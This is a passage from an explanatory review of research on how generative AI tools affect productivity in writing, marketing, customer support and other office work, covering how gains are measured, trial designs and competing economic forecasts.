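# Productivity Effects of AI Tools Outside Software Development: What the Evidence Shows

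## What counts as a productivity gain and how it is tested

Generative AI tools produce text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. Those used in offices mostly run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text and can then draft letters, condense contracts or suggest replies to customers. OpenAI brought the technology to a wide public with ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists soon asked whether it makes office workers more productive, starting with the writing trial in Noy and Zhang's *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). By May 2025, Coupé and Wu's *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (2025) had pooled 45 studies, 13 of them on programming. Outside programming, the question covers five kinds of work: writing, business analysis, customer support,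 legal work and administration.

Trials have found large gains on some tasks, none on others and losses on a few, while surveys of workers and firms point to much smaller effects overall. Some of this variation is real, but some arises because people use "productivity" to mean several different quantities, and because some research designs are much better than others at showing that an AI tool caused the change.

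### Five quantities that share a name

The *Office of Productivity and Technology* at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the official American figures, gives the standard definition of labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked. For a single office worker, the equivalent is output of a given quality per hour of work. A person who writes twice as many reports in the same hours, but half of them unusable, is no more productive. A change in speed alone is a time saving, which may or may not turn into a productivity gain.

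Time per task is the easiest quantity to measure, but the same result can be reported as two different percentages. If a job that took 30 minutes now takes 20, the time has fallen by a third and the rate of work on that job has risen by half. It is worth checking which figure an author reports.

Quality is harder to measure because there is usually more than one sensible way to do it. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI tool that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave to some of its customer-service staff. They measured customer ratings and how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ratings rose, but repeat contacts did not change detectably, so a company that tracked only one of these measures could have reached a different conclusion about the tool's effect on quality.

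When output can be counted, output per hour combines speed and quality. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, counted the customer issues that each support worker at a software company resolved per hour. That number depends on how long a chat takes, how many chats the worker handles at once, and what share of them end with the problem solved. Few office jobs have output that is so easy to count. Of the studies that Coupé and Wu collected, 35 measured quantity or speed and 25 measured quality, with some measuring both. They question how to compare five more lines of code an hour with one more point on a ten-point creativity scale. They convert what they can to percentage changes, but those percentages still measure different things.

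Revenue per worker is a firm's sales divided by its headcount. It changes with prices and demand as well as with work done. A law firm that raises its fees by 5% and keeps its clients earns more per lawyer even if its lawyers do the same work as before. Conversely, if a firm passes its time savings on to clients as lower prices, its revenue per worker may stay flat while its output per hour rises. To avoid this problem, BLS usually measures an industry's output by adjusting its sales for price changes.

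National output per hour is gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) divided by all hours worked. It grows slowly. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) puts average growth across the organisation's mostly rich member countries at 1.2% for 2024, so a 30% improvement on one task and a 1% improvement in a country are on different scales. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, so if a worker saves ten minutes and spends them waiting, measured hours don't fall. It also leaves government out of its main productivity measure, because statisticians estimate government output largely from staff pay, a method that shows little or no productivity growth even if staff get more done. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics,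 summarises an argument by the economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts may also miss gains that come as better quality or saved time.

Saving time on a task does not necessarily raise output per paid hour. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company works an eight-hour day and answers ten claim letters, each taking 30 minutes. An AI tool cuts the time to 20 minutes a letter without changing the quality. The clerk now spends three hours and 20 minutes a day on letters instead of five hours, which would count as a large gain in a trial that measured time per letter. But only ten claims come in each day, so the company still sends ten letters, pays for eight hours and collects the same premiums. Output stays at 1.25 letters per paid hour, and neither the company's revenue per worker nor the country's output per hour changes. Output per paid hour would rise only if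 the clerk used the spare 100 minutes for other valuable work or the company paid for fewer hours.

### Assistants and agents

The tools are either assistants or agents. An assistant answers questions or drafts text while a person does the task and decides what to use. Alibaba's tool was an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a message, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. An agent carries out a task of several steps itself, and a person assigns the work or checks it. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that the OECD also defines agents as using tools and adapting to changing inputs with some degree of autonomy.

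Researchers need to time different things for assistants and agents. With an assistant, they time the worker doing the task. With an agent, most of the human time goes into giving instructions and into rework, which means checking, correcting or redoing what the AI produced. Assistants also create rework. In both cases a colleague may end up doing it, and timing only the first worker would then miss it. Coupé and Wu excluded studies of AI working without substantial human help, so their 45 studies are in effect about assistants.

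### From the laboratory to the questionnaire

Whichever measure of productivity is used, nobody can observe what the same workers would have done in the same weeks without the tool. *Test, learn, adapt*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, describes every method of evaluation as an attempt to estimate this with a comparison group. That group has to be similar to the workers who use the tool, but people who take up a new tool on their own initiative tend to differ from those who don't. They may be keener or more skilled, or have jobs that suit the tool.

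Random assignment deals with this directly. If chance decides who gets the tool, the two groups differ only by luck in a large enough sample. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, which the British evidence centre What Works Growth uses to sift evaluations, reserves the highest of its five levels for such designs.

In a laboratory trial, researchers give everyone the same tasks and let a random half use the tool. Many of these trials run online. Because the tasks are identical, researchers can fairly compare how long people take and how good their work is. The better trials grade quality blind, meaning that graders don't know whether the author had AI. Otherwise, graders' opinions of AI could bias their scores in either direction. Noy and Zhang hired graders from the writers' own occupations and had three of them read each text. Their scores for the same text correlated at only 0.44,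 where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a single grader's score is not very reliable. Even in a blind trial, graders may guess that a text was written with AI if the prose is smooth in a familiar way.

The main weakness of laboratory experiments is their tasks, which have to be short and self-contained enough for strangers to do. Chatbots are likely to appear most useful on tasks like these.

In a workplace randomized trial, an employer gives the tool to a random selection of staff, who then do their ordinary work instead of set tasks. This design is just as strong on cause and effect as a trial with set tasks, and a much better guide to what a company will see if it buys the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant across 66 large firms and 7,137 workers. Productivity is harder to measure in this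 kind of trial because everyone's work is different. The researchers could see how long people spent in their email but not what they wrote, so they could report changes in working time but had no clear measure of productivity. The comparison group is also harder to control, since workers without Copilot were free to use ChatGPT.

Companies seldom assign a tool at random, but they often introduce it in stages, and the people still waiting can then serve as the comparison group. The strength of this evidence depends on why some people got the tool first. If the order was as good as random, the design comes close to a randomised trial. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the supplier could train only a few small groups each week and the company had paid for a fixed number of licences. Within those limits, managers chose who went when, mainly to keep the chat lines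 open. This is better than letting the keenest workers volunteer, but the order was not random.

Researchers usually analyse a rollout by difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed over time for adopters and for similar people who had not adopted. If adopters' output rises by 10% in a year and the others' rises by 6%, the estimated effect is four percentage points. The support workers' raw averages overstate the tool's effect. Those with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by those who never got it. But they had already been resolving 2.0 an hour before the tool arrived, so managers had evidently given it to stronger staff. Their gain over their own earlier rate was 25%, which still includes whatever they would have learned anyway from more months on the job. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the calendar month, each worker's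 usual productivity and time in the post, the estimate was 15%.

Companies and researchers can also use difference-in-differences when there was no planned rollout and adopters chose the tool themselves, but the evidence is weaker. The method assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed the same trend without the tool. J-PAL's *Impact evaluation methods* suggests checking whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, but past trends cannot rule out that a firm hired a better manager in the same month it bought AI. On the What Works Growth scale, difference-in-differences is at level three, and simple comparisons of users with non-users, or of before with after, are at level one or two.

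Surveys can ask workers to estimate how much longer a job would have taken without AI. These self-reported time savings have no actual comparison group, so they don't meet even the lowest level of the scale, which requires a comparison between groups or over time. Coupé and Wu excluded studies of perceived productivity altogether. Surveys are still the best way to learn how many people use these tools and for what, which a trial with a few hundred volunteers cannot show.

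A study's design seems to affect its results as well as their reliability. In Coupé and Wu's collection, 33 studies randomly assigned access to AI and eight relied on events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The randomized studies tended to show a stronger link between AI and productivity, possibly because experimenters pick tasks that suit the tool. Coupé and Wu are wary of reading much into such contrasts because the studies are few and differ in many other ways.

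### The effect of access and the effect of use

Randomization decides who gets an offer. It cannot make people accept, and so most trials yield two estimates.

Suppose researchers offer a tool to 100 people, and 80 of them use it. Over a week, the 100 spend on average one hour less on their work than a comparison group that got no offer. That one hour is the effect of access, or intention-to-treat effect. The average includes the 20 people who never opened the tool, which J-PAL's *Threats and Analysis* describes as dilution. If those 20 saved nothing, the 80 users account for the group's entire saving of 100 hours, or 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 hours each. That is the effect of use, or local average treatment effect.

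In real trials, some of the comparison group usually use the tool too. If 15 in every 100 of them found it by themselves, the offer raised use by only 65 people in 100 (from 15 to 80), and the same one-hour gap implies 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54 hours per user. In Noy and Zhang's trial, somewhere between 10% and 20% of the comparison group used ChatGPT. Strictly, the result now applies only to people who used the tool because they were offered it. It isn't a reliable estimate for people who would have used it anyway or those who never will.

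An employer considering licences for everybody should care about the effect of access, because some licences will go unused. The effect of use is more informative for a worker who intends to use the tool. J-PAL's *Data analysis* notes that the average effect across everyone often lies between the two, since people who take up an offer tend to be those who gain more from it.

Dividing the effect of an offer by the share of people who take it up assumes that the offer changes nothing for everyone else. That is reasonably safe when "use" means ever opening the tool, but less so when researchers set the bar higher. In the Copilot trial, access cut the time that workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. Over 90% of those with access tried Copilot at least once, so on the loosest definition the effect of use would be barely larger. Dillon and colleagues instead counted as users those who turned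 to Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and estimated a saving of 3.6 hours for them. That estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole saving to these regular users, while workers who used Copilot one week in three presumably saved a little time too.

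## Three views of how much AI raises productivity

AI companies and some economists hold that the productivity gains from AI are large, reach most kinds of office work and grow with each new model. Others think the gains are real but depend on the task, the worker and how an organisation arranges its work. Sceptics think the gains are small, or that nobody has yet shown them beyond the tasks researchers chose to test. These groups overlap, as some sellers of AI publish evidence that fits the cautious positions, and two economists whose study sceptics often cite do not share the sceptics' conclusion.

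### Large, general and growing with each model

The companies that sell the tools make this case most fully. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms for *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). Users of the business version of ChatGPT said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. Accounting and finance staff reported the most time saved per message, ahead of engineers, which supports the claim that the gains go well beyond programming. People who used the tool for more kinds of task also reported saving much more time. All these savings are self-reported. OpenAI concludes that the benefits are "already materializing across core enterprise functions". Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, compares AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which created much of their value after firms had worked out how to use them at scale.

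*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is a study by Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. For each of 100,000 conversations, the researchers used Claude to estimate how long a professional would have needed to do the task without AI and how long the person took with Claude's help. By these estimates, people finished in about 80% less time. The researchers weighted each task by its share of an occupation's working time and by that occupation's share of national wages. They counted no gain on tasks missing from their sample and assumed that the whole economy would adopt the tools within ten years. They estimated that AI would raise annual growth in American labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points, enough to double the recent rate.

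Anthropic suggests that its figure could prove an "approximate lower bound" as models improve, because the estimate holds their abilities fixed at the 2025 level. Other parts of the method push the estimate up. The conversations don't show how long people spent checking or fixing answers afterwards, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably makes its estimated savings too high. It checked Claude's time estimates against recorded times only for software tasks. Anthropic (2026) has since begun to measure how often Claude succeeds at a task, which matters because a quick but failed attempt saves no time.

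The claim that productivity gains grow with each model rests mostly on customer behavior. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (Mokski and Sarkar, 2026) reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models, which people typically use for harder and longer problems, have tripled in seven months. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside its original audience of programmers.

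Businesses keep giving longer jobs to stronger models, so they probably gain something from it, but this doesn't tell us how much. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated about 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but presumably did not complete 13 times as much legal work.

Data on Anthropic's own staff come closer to measuring output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that as agents spread through the company, each sales representative closed more sales and the company processed more contracts. It also finds that individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. This last comparison tracks the same people over time, so it doesn't simply reflect better workers adopting first. But sales per representative would probably have risen anyway at a company growing as quickly as Anthropic.

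The best-known advocate among economists is Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and co-wrote the customer-support study at the software company. In a Financial Times article, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, he wrote that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". He argued that because the US government had cut its estimate of job growth while GDP was growing strongly, each worker must have been producing more. Alex Imas had written that the gains in small studies were not yet reaching national statistics, but in March 2026 he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, his running review of the research, that he now thinks they are starting to. He adds that the economist Jason Furman now shares Brynjolfsson's view.

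The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions that the data are noisy and that the growth in GDP could come from spending on AI infrastructure instead of from workers using AI. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

### Dependent on the task, the worker and the workplace

The best-known metaphor for this position comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick, Karim Lakhani and their co-authors. In their trial at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, AI improved consultants' work on one set of tasks and made it worse on another task, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. They use "jagged technological frontier" to mean the uneven line between tasks that a model does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it gets wrong.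 A plainer name is the capability boundary.

They argue that workers can't see this boundary in advance. Language models have abilities that nobody set out to build, and these change quickly. Developers offer little guidance, so people learn by trial and error. A model's wrong answers can also be as convincing as its right ones. A consultant may therefore cross the boundary several times in one assignment without noticing, and rely on the tool just where it needs closer supervision. For this reason, Dell'Acqua and his co-authors think the value of AI in such work "will critically depend on human judgment", especially about which steps to hand over.

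Like the optimists, they expect the effects to grow as models improve, but the two groups disagree about whether the gains will be even. Their trial can't show how often AI does harm, because they deliberately chose a task on which it would. The trial also used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so some tasks that were outside the boundary then must be inside it now.

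How much AI raises productivity depends on the worker and the employer as well as the task. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, all in occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful. About 7% of workers used chatbots daily at workplaces that neither encouraged them nor provided tools or training. At workplaces that did all three, the share was 28%, and reported benefits were also highest. Humlum and Vestergaard think the tool and the employer's investment each make the other more valuable. But employers whose work suits chatbots also have the most reason to promote them, so some of the difference may come from the work itself.

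Humlum and Vestergaard also draw on David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who argues that generative AI can help people enter new occupations by giving them access to expertise that used to be scarce. If he is right, newcomers have more to gain than experts because they lack that expertise. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Autor's work with Neil Thompson for a possible downside, that using a chatbot may draw people away from the more valuable parts of their jobs.

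Research by companies that sell AI often supports this conditional view. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. OpenAI argues that the main constraint on organisations is now their own readiness, and no longer the quality of the models. Anthropic estimated from conversations that AI saved a great deal of time on compiling information from reports but little on checking diagnostic images. If a job contains both kinds of task, the one that AI barely speeds up soon limits how much faster the whole job can be done.

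Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which also takes work.

The answer "it depends" can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. It becomes useful when someone can say beforehand which tasks, workers and workplaces will gain, and Dell'Acqua and his co-authors argue that this is hard for individual workers.

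### Small, or unproven beyond selected tasks

In the sceptical view, AI can produce large gains in trials and still barely raise a country's productivity, because the tasks it improves may make up a small share of the economy's costs. Suppose AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30%, and those tasks make up 2% of all costs. The total saving is 0.6%, or about 0.06% a year if firms take ten years to adopt the tools.

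In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, predicted that over ten years AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. Anthropic used essentially the same method, and its estimates imply about 1.1% a year, some 15 times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with another from 2024, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They used his formula but reached a very different answer because they started from different assumptions.

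The disagreement is thus about two inputs to the formula, which are how many tasks AI will affect within the decade and how much it will save on each. Acemoglu's numbers for both are much lower than Anthropic's. He expects savings to shrink as AI spreads because early trials mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. Work that depends on context and has no agreed measure of success should benefit less. This fits Coupé and Wu's suspicion that experimenters pick tasks that suit the tool. However, Acemoglu chose his numbers before agents became common in offices, and anyone who thinks newer models can handle many more tasks has good reason to raise them.

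Surveys of firms and national figures have mostly supported the sceptics so far. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that firms had widely adopted generative AI but saw limited effects on employment or revenue productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written at the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, which directly challenges Brynjolfsson's reading. Fortune reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

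These findings are weaker evidence about the effects on heavy users. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would keep the national effect small even if committed users gained a lot. They are sceptical only about present effects, and think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users' pay and recorded hours had not changed detectably two years after ChatGPT's launch, and they could rule out average effects above 2%. People often cite their paper, which was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* in an earlier version, as evidence that AI has done little. But Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that "technological change reshapes work well before it surfaces in earnings or hours", and workers were already taking on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. Unchanged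 pay and hours are also compatible with higher productivity, since someone can get more done in the same week for the same salary.

### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Do task-level gains hold across kinds of work? The optimists point to the breadth of what customers ask AI to do, but customers choose tasks where they expect it to help. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors found gains and losses within one profession, and Acemoglu expects the untested tasks to be the less promising ones. Comparing trials of writing, customer support, consulting, legal work and administration is the obvious way to find out.

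2. Do newer models and agents extend the gains? Several of the studies behind the cautious views are old by the standards of this technology: the consulting trial dates from 2023 and the Danish data end in 2024. Yet a stronger model doesn't remove the need for someone to judge its work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable. Better models may shrink that problem, or people may simply hand over harder tasks.

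3. Can the measurements be trusted? Estimates by workers or by Claude may leave out rework, and counts of messages measure activity. Trial results depend on which tasks the researchers picked and how old the model was. The errors run in both directions, so discounting every figure by the same amount would not help.

4. Does saved time become output? In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, but the survey did not measure what those tasks produced. Acemoglu's formula and Anthropic's both treat a saving on a task as a gain for the economy. If the spare time produces nothing more, as with the insurance clerk, both forecasts are too high.

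## Writing tasks: faster and better in controlled trials

Noy and Zhang ran their writing trial in January and February 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. The trial provides little evidence about what current models can do, but it shows clearly how a chatbot saves a writer time.

The 453 participants were college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes each, and most participants said they had done similar ones at work. Blind graders scored each text from 1 to 7, and participants earned $10 plus up to $14 depending on their grades.

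Everyone did the first task unaided. Noy and Zhang then told a random half to register for ChatGPT and showed them how to use it. The other half registered for Overleaf, an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to open an account. On the second task, 80% of those offered ChatGPT used it.

The group offered ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, versus 27 for the comparison group, and its average grade was about 4.5 versus 3.8. Noy and Zhang report a 40% reduction in time and an 18% improvement in quality. At that speed, people could write about two-thirds more texts an hour. These figures measure the effect of being offered ChatGPT, whether or not people used it, so they understate its effect on those who did.

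To test whether people finished sooner only because they settled for a decent grade, Noy and Zhang paid some participants an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. These participants saved just as much time. Noy and Zhang also had a fifth of the participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. Grades in that group still rose by a third of a standard deviation with ChatGPT, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

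### Less drafting and very light editing

Noy and Zhang (working paper, March 2023) asked participants how they had divided their time. Without ChatGPT, people spent about a quarter of their time brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled.

Most participants did very little editing, however. The researchers saved a copy of each text every minute, so they could see what happened after someone pasted in a large block, presumably from ChatGPT. People who said they had edited the text were active for only 3.3 minutes afterwards on average, and mostly changed a placeholder or moved a sentence. If editing had taken up more than half of a 17-minute task, it would have lasted at least eight minutes. Participants may have overestimated their editing time, or counted the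 time they spent reading ChatGPT's answer before pasting it.

People who spent longer editing the pasted text got no better grades, and graders scored raw ChatGPT output as highly as the texts that participants handed in. The working paper concludes that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort and did little to complement people's skills. The published article is more cautious, noting that the same facts could mean ChatGPT will displace writers or help them get more work done.

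The benefit also seems to depend on how much text the tool supplies. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which one-sentence AI suggestions did not improve people's writing. Paragraph-length suggestions improved both quality and productivity, but writers were less satisfied and felt less ownership of the text.

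Noy and Zhang also checked whether participants used ChatGPT in their jobs after the trial. Two weeks later, 34% of those who had been offered it had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the comparison group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Many people had evidently not known what the tool could do for them. But users rated it less useful at work than participants had in the trial (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4). About a third of non-users said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers.

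### Speed and accuracy in Microsoft's trials

In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* (2023), Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, all then at Microsoft, tested a new AI product on a wider range of office work. In two randomized trials with 310 people in total, they asked participants to find information in files, emails and calendars, catch up on a missed online meeting, and write marketing copy. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what they had found, so the researchers could score accuracy separately from speed.

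People with the tool were significantly faster, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy and quality, so the time saving did not come from careless work. This does not by itself show that their answers were better. *Measuring the impact of AI tools on worker productivity through lab experiments* (Edelman, Farach and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides on a series of such experiments with Microsoft's Copilot, reports that people with Copilot were broadly faster and also more accurate. The slides describe one set of tasks, about a fictional laptop, as "realistic, if idealized".

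### What readers did

Businesses usually want a text to get someone to buy, click or reply, and a grader's score measures that only indirectly. Several newer trials measure these responses directly.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three trials with Wine Access, an online wine shop that emails its subscribers twice a day about a single bottle. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, they randomly divided 27,500 subscribers into four groups. One group got no newsletter. The others each got newsletters from a different source: three staff writers, an AI model, or an AI model with a person editing the draft. The writers and the model worked from the same facts about each wine. A staff writer needed about three hours per email.

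All three kinds of newsletter sold far more wine than no newsletter, and their profits were generally indistinguishable from one another. As in Noy and Zhang's trial, human editing had no detectable benefit. Two of the trials used a custom model trained on the company's best emails. The third used Anthropic's Claude with a simple prompt, and Claude's emails earned significantly more gross profit on the featured wines than the staff's. The researchers projected annual profits of about $5.5 million with Claude and $5 million with the writers.

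The savings on writing are easier to establish. The three writers cost $375,000 a year, and Dubé and Xu calculate that handing the work to AI would cut this by 83% to 90%, or by 75% to 83% if a person edited the drafts. But "indistinguishable" sales could still differ moderately, because few people buy a particular bottle on a particular day and the groups are small. *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*, the registration of a Wine Access trial in early 2025, lists only 9,000 subscribers per group.

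In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make online adverts for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could chat, rewrite the copy and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an advert. In 40 minutes, people with the agent made 50% more adverts per worker than people in human pairs. Human pairs still made more in total, about 7.6 adverts compared with 5.8 for one person with the agent, so a second person added more than the agent did. The study had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to what one person could do.

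Graders gave the AI-assisted adverts higher marks for text (by 0.32 points out of 7) and lower marks for images (by 0.14). Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of advert did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report. The true click rates could still differ by around 5% in either direction.

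The graders' scores only weakly predicted how readers behaved. Each extra point for text went with a click rate about 3.5% higher, so an improvement of 0.32 points would raise clicks by only about 1%. Ju and Aral (2025) found a similar link in *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, which covers only the adverts made with AI. Even a clear improvement in graded quality may therefore be worth little in the market.

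Researchers have also measured sales at a large online retailer that sells across borders. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report randomized experiments there in 2023 and 2024. One author was an employee of the retailer and two others were consultants to it. The results for three kinds of writing were quite different:

- AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1% among 4.8 million shoppers, and buyers returned fewer products.
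- AI-written phone notifications raised sales by 1.6%, which could be chance, although significantly more people bought something. Only about 40% of the group assigned to AI messages received them, so the full effect may be larger.
- AI-written titles for Google adverts lowered sales by 4.5%, which could also be chance. These adverts got fewer views and clicks.

The results probably differ more because of what the AI text was compared with than because of how well it was written. Nearly half of the retailer's own products previously had little or no description, so the first experiment often compared some text with almost none. The Google titles were compared with titles by sellers, who knew which words shoppers search for. Fang and colleagues think the model left those words out because it was not trained for advertising.

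Other results are also mixed. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) covers three experiments with over a million customers of a video game company. AI revision raised the share of emails opened by up to 22% and clicks by up to 20%, but its effects on customer retention varied. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that charity appeals by GPT-4.5 outperformed those by human writers when readers could give away part of a ten-cent bonus, a real choice but one with very little money at stake. *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) covers 16,880 work emails, some rewritten by GPT-5, sent by 121 employees at six companies. The rewriting changed the tone but had no direct effect on whether people opened or answered the emails, or how quickly.

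AI-written copy usually does about as well with readers as copy by paid writers, and sometimes better. Most of the productivity gain comes from saving time. Sales rise mainly where a business previously had no text or sent everyone the same text.

### Texts that resemble one another

When many people use the same AI tool, their texts may become more alike, which grading each text separately can miss. Ju and Aral used software to represent each advert's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how far each advert was from its group's average. The AI-assisted adverts were closer together. People who left more of the writing to the AI agent also produced more typical adverts.

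This kind of similarity score responds first to the length of a text, according to the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026). People working with the agent left fewer parts of their adverts blank, so some of the similarity could come from their texts being closer in length.

However, the finding rests on more than one trial. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers several controlled studies, though it describes their support for the claim as only partial. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people were less diverse when the writers worked with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that story ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) attributes a similar result for brainstorming to the model proposing similar ideas to different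 users, who cannot see what the others got.

Switching AI suppliers may do little to keep writing distinctive, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that style converges even when people use models from different companies. Its own randomized trials found that the models can also influence the views people express, which is a more serious problem for someone writing a recommendation than for someone selling wine.

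AI can also make texts more varied when it replaces mass mailings. The retailer's staff used to write a few dozen notifications a month for hundreds of millions of customers. In the experiment, the comparison group received about 2,000 different messages in total, while the AI produced nearly 2.7 million. Similarity is a greater concern when people would otherwise have written their own texts, such as job applications or proposals from rival firms.

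### Why writing is a favourable case

Writing suits these tools for three reasons. Checking a press release by reading it takes far less time than writing it. A flawed draft is still useful because the writer can keep the good paragraphs and replace the rest. And the person asking often supplies the facts, as Wine Access did with its tasting notes, so the model is less likely to invent any.

Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, and needed neither knowledge of a particular company nor precise facts. Grading for accuracy would have required either artificial tasks or more fact-checking than they could manage. Noy expects smaller time savings in real work "because you need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts" (MIT News, *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*). Newer models can look things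 up and read a company's files, so they may need less briefing. But someone who signs a report still has to know that its sources support its claims, and checking a paragraph's sources can take as long as writing it, most clearly in legal drafting.

The evidence is also thinner for writing that has to be original. *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* describes a three-day trial in which 22 early-career social scientists worked on their own manuscripts, some with GPT-4 and some without AI. Expert reviewers found that GPT-4 made the papers clearer and more coherent, but saw no improvement in originality, rigour, depth or use of the literature. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. Still, the improvements were in the qualities that readers notice first and that graders of short business texts are likely to reward. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of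 Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students wrote longer essays with shorter sentences and simpler words when they had AI, and independent graders rated these essays higher.

Most of the readers in these trials were strangers to the writer or customers on a mailing list. A long-standing client, by contrast, may value the time someone spent on a letter. Noy and Zhang suggest that a written message used to be evidence that a company had put at least some human thought into it, and that people may want fewer such messages if this is no longer true. A two-week trial of wine newsletters can't test whether demand would fall in this way.

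## Customer support: gains measured on the job

The clearest workplace evidence comes from customer support, mainly because the job generates so much data. A worker handles hundreds of similar cases a month, the chat software records each one's start and end, and some customers rate the service afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare similar tasks as people do their normal work, which is much harder with press releases or strategy papers. Companies also keep transcripts of old chats, which suppliers can use to train a tool.

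### Technical support at a software company

The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied sells business software to small American firms. Most of its support workers were in the Philippines. They answered questions about things like payroll, taxes and account access. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and workers spent much of that time figuring out what was wrong. The company gave each new chat to whoever was free, so workers couldn't pick the easy customers.

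The supplier built its assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained it further on the company's past chats, which were labeled with whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company counted that worker among its best. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could ignore both. It made no suggestions when it had too little training data for the situation. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 received the tool.

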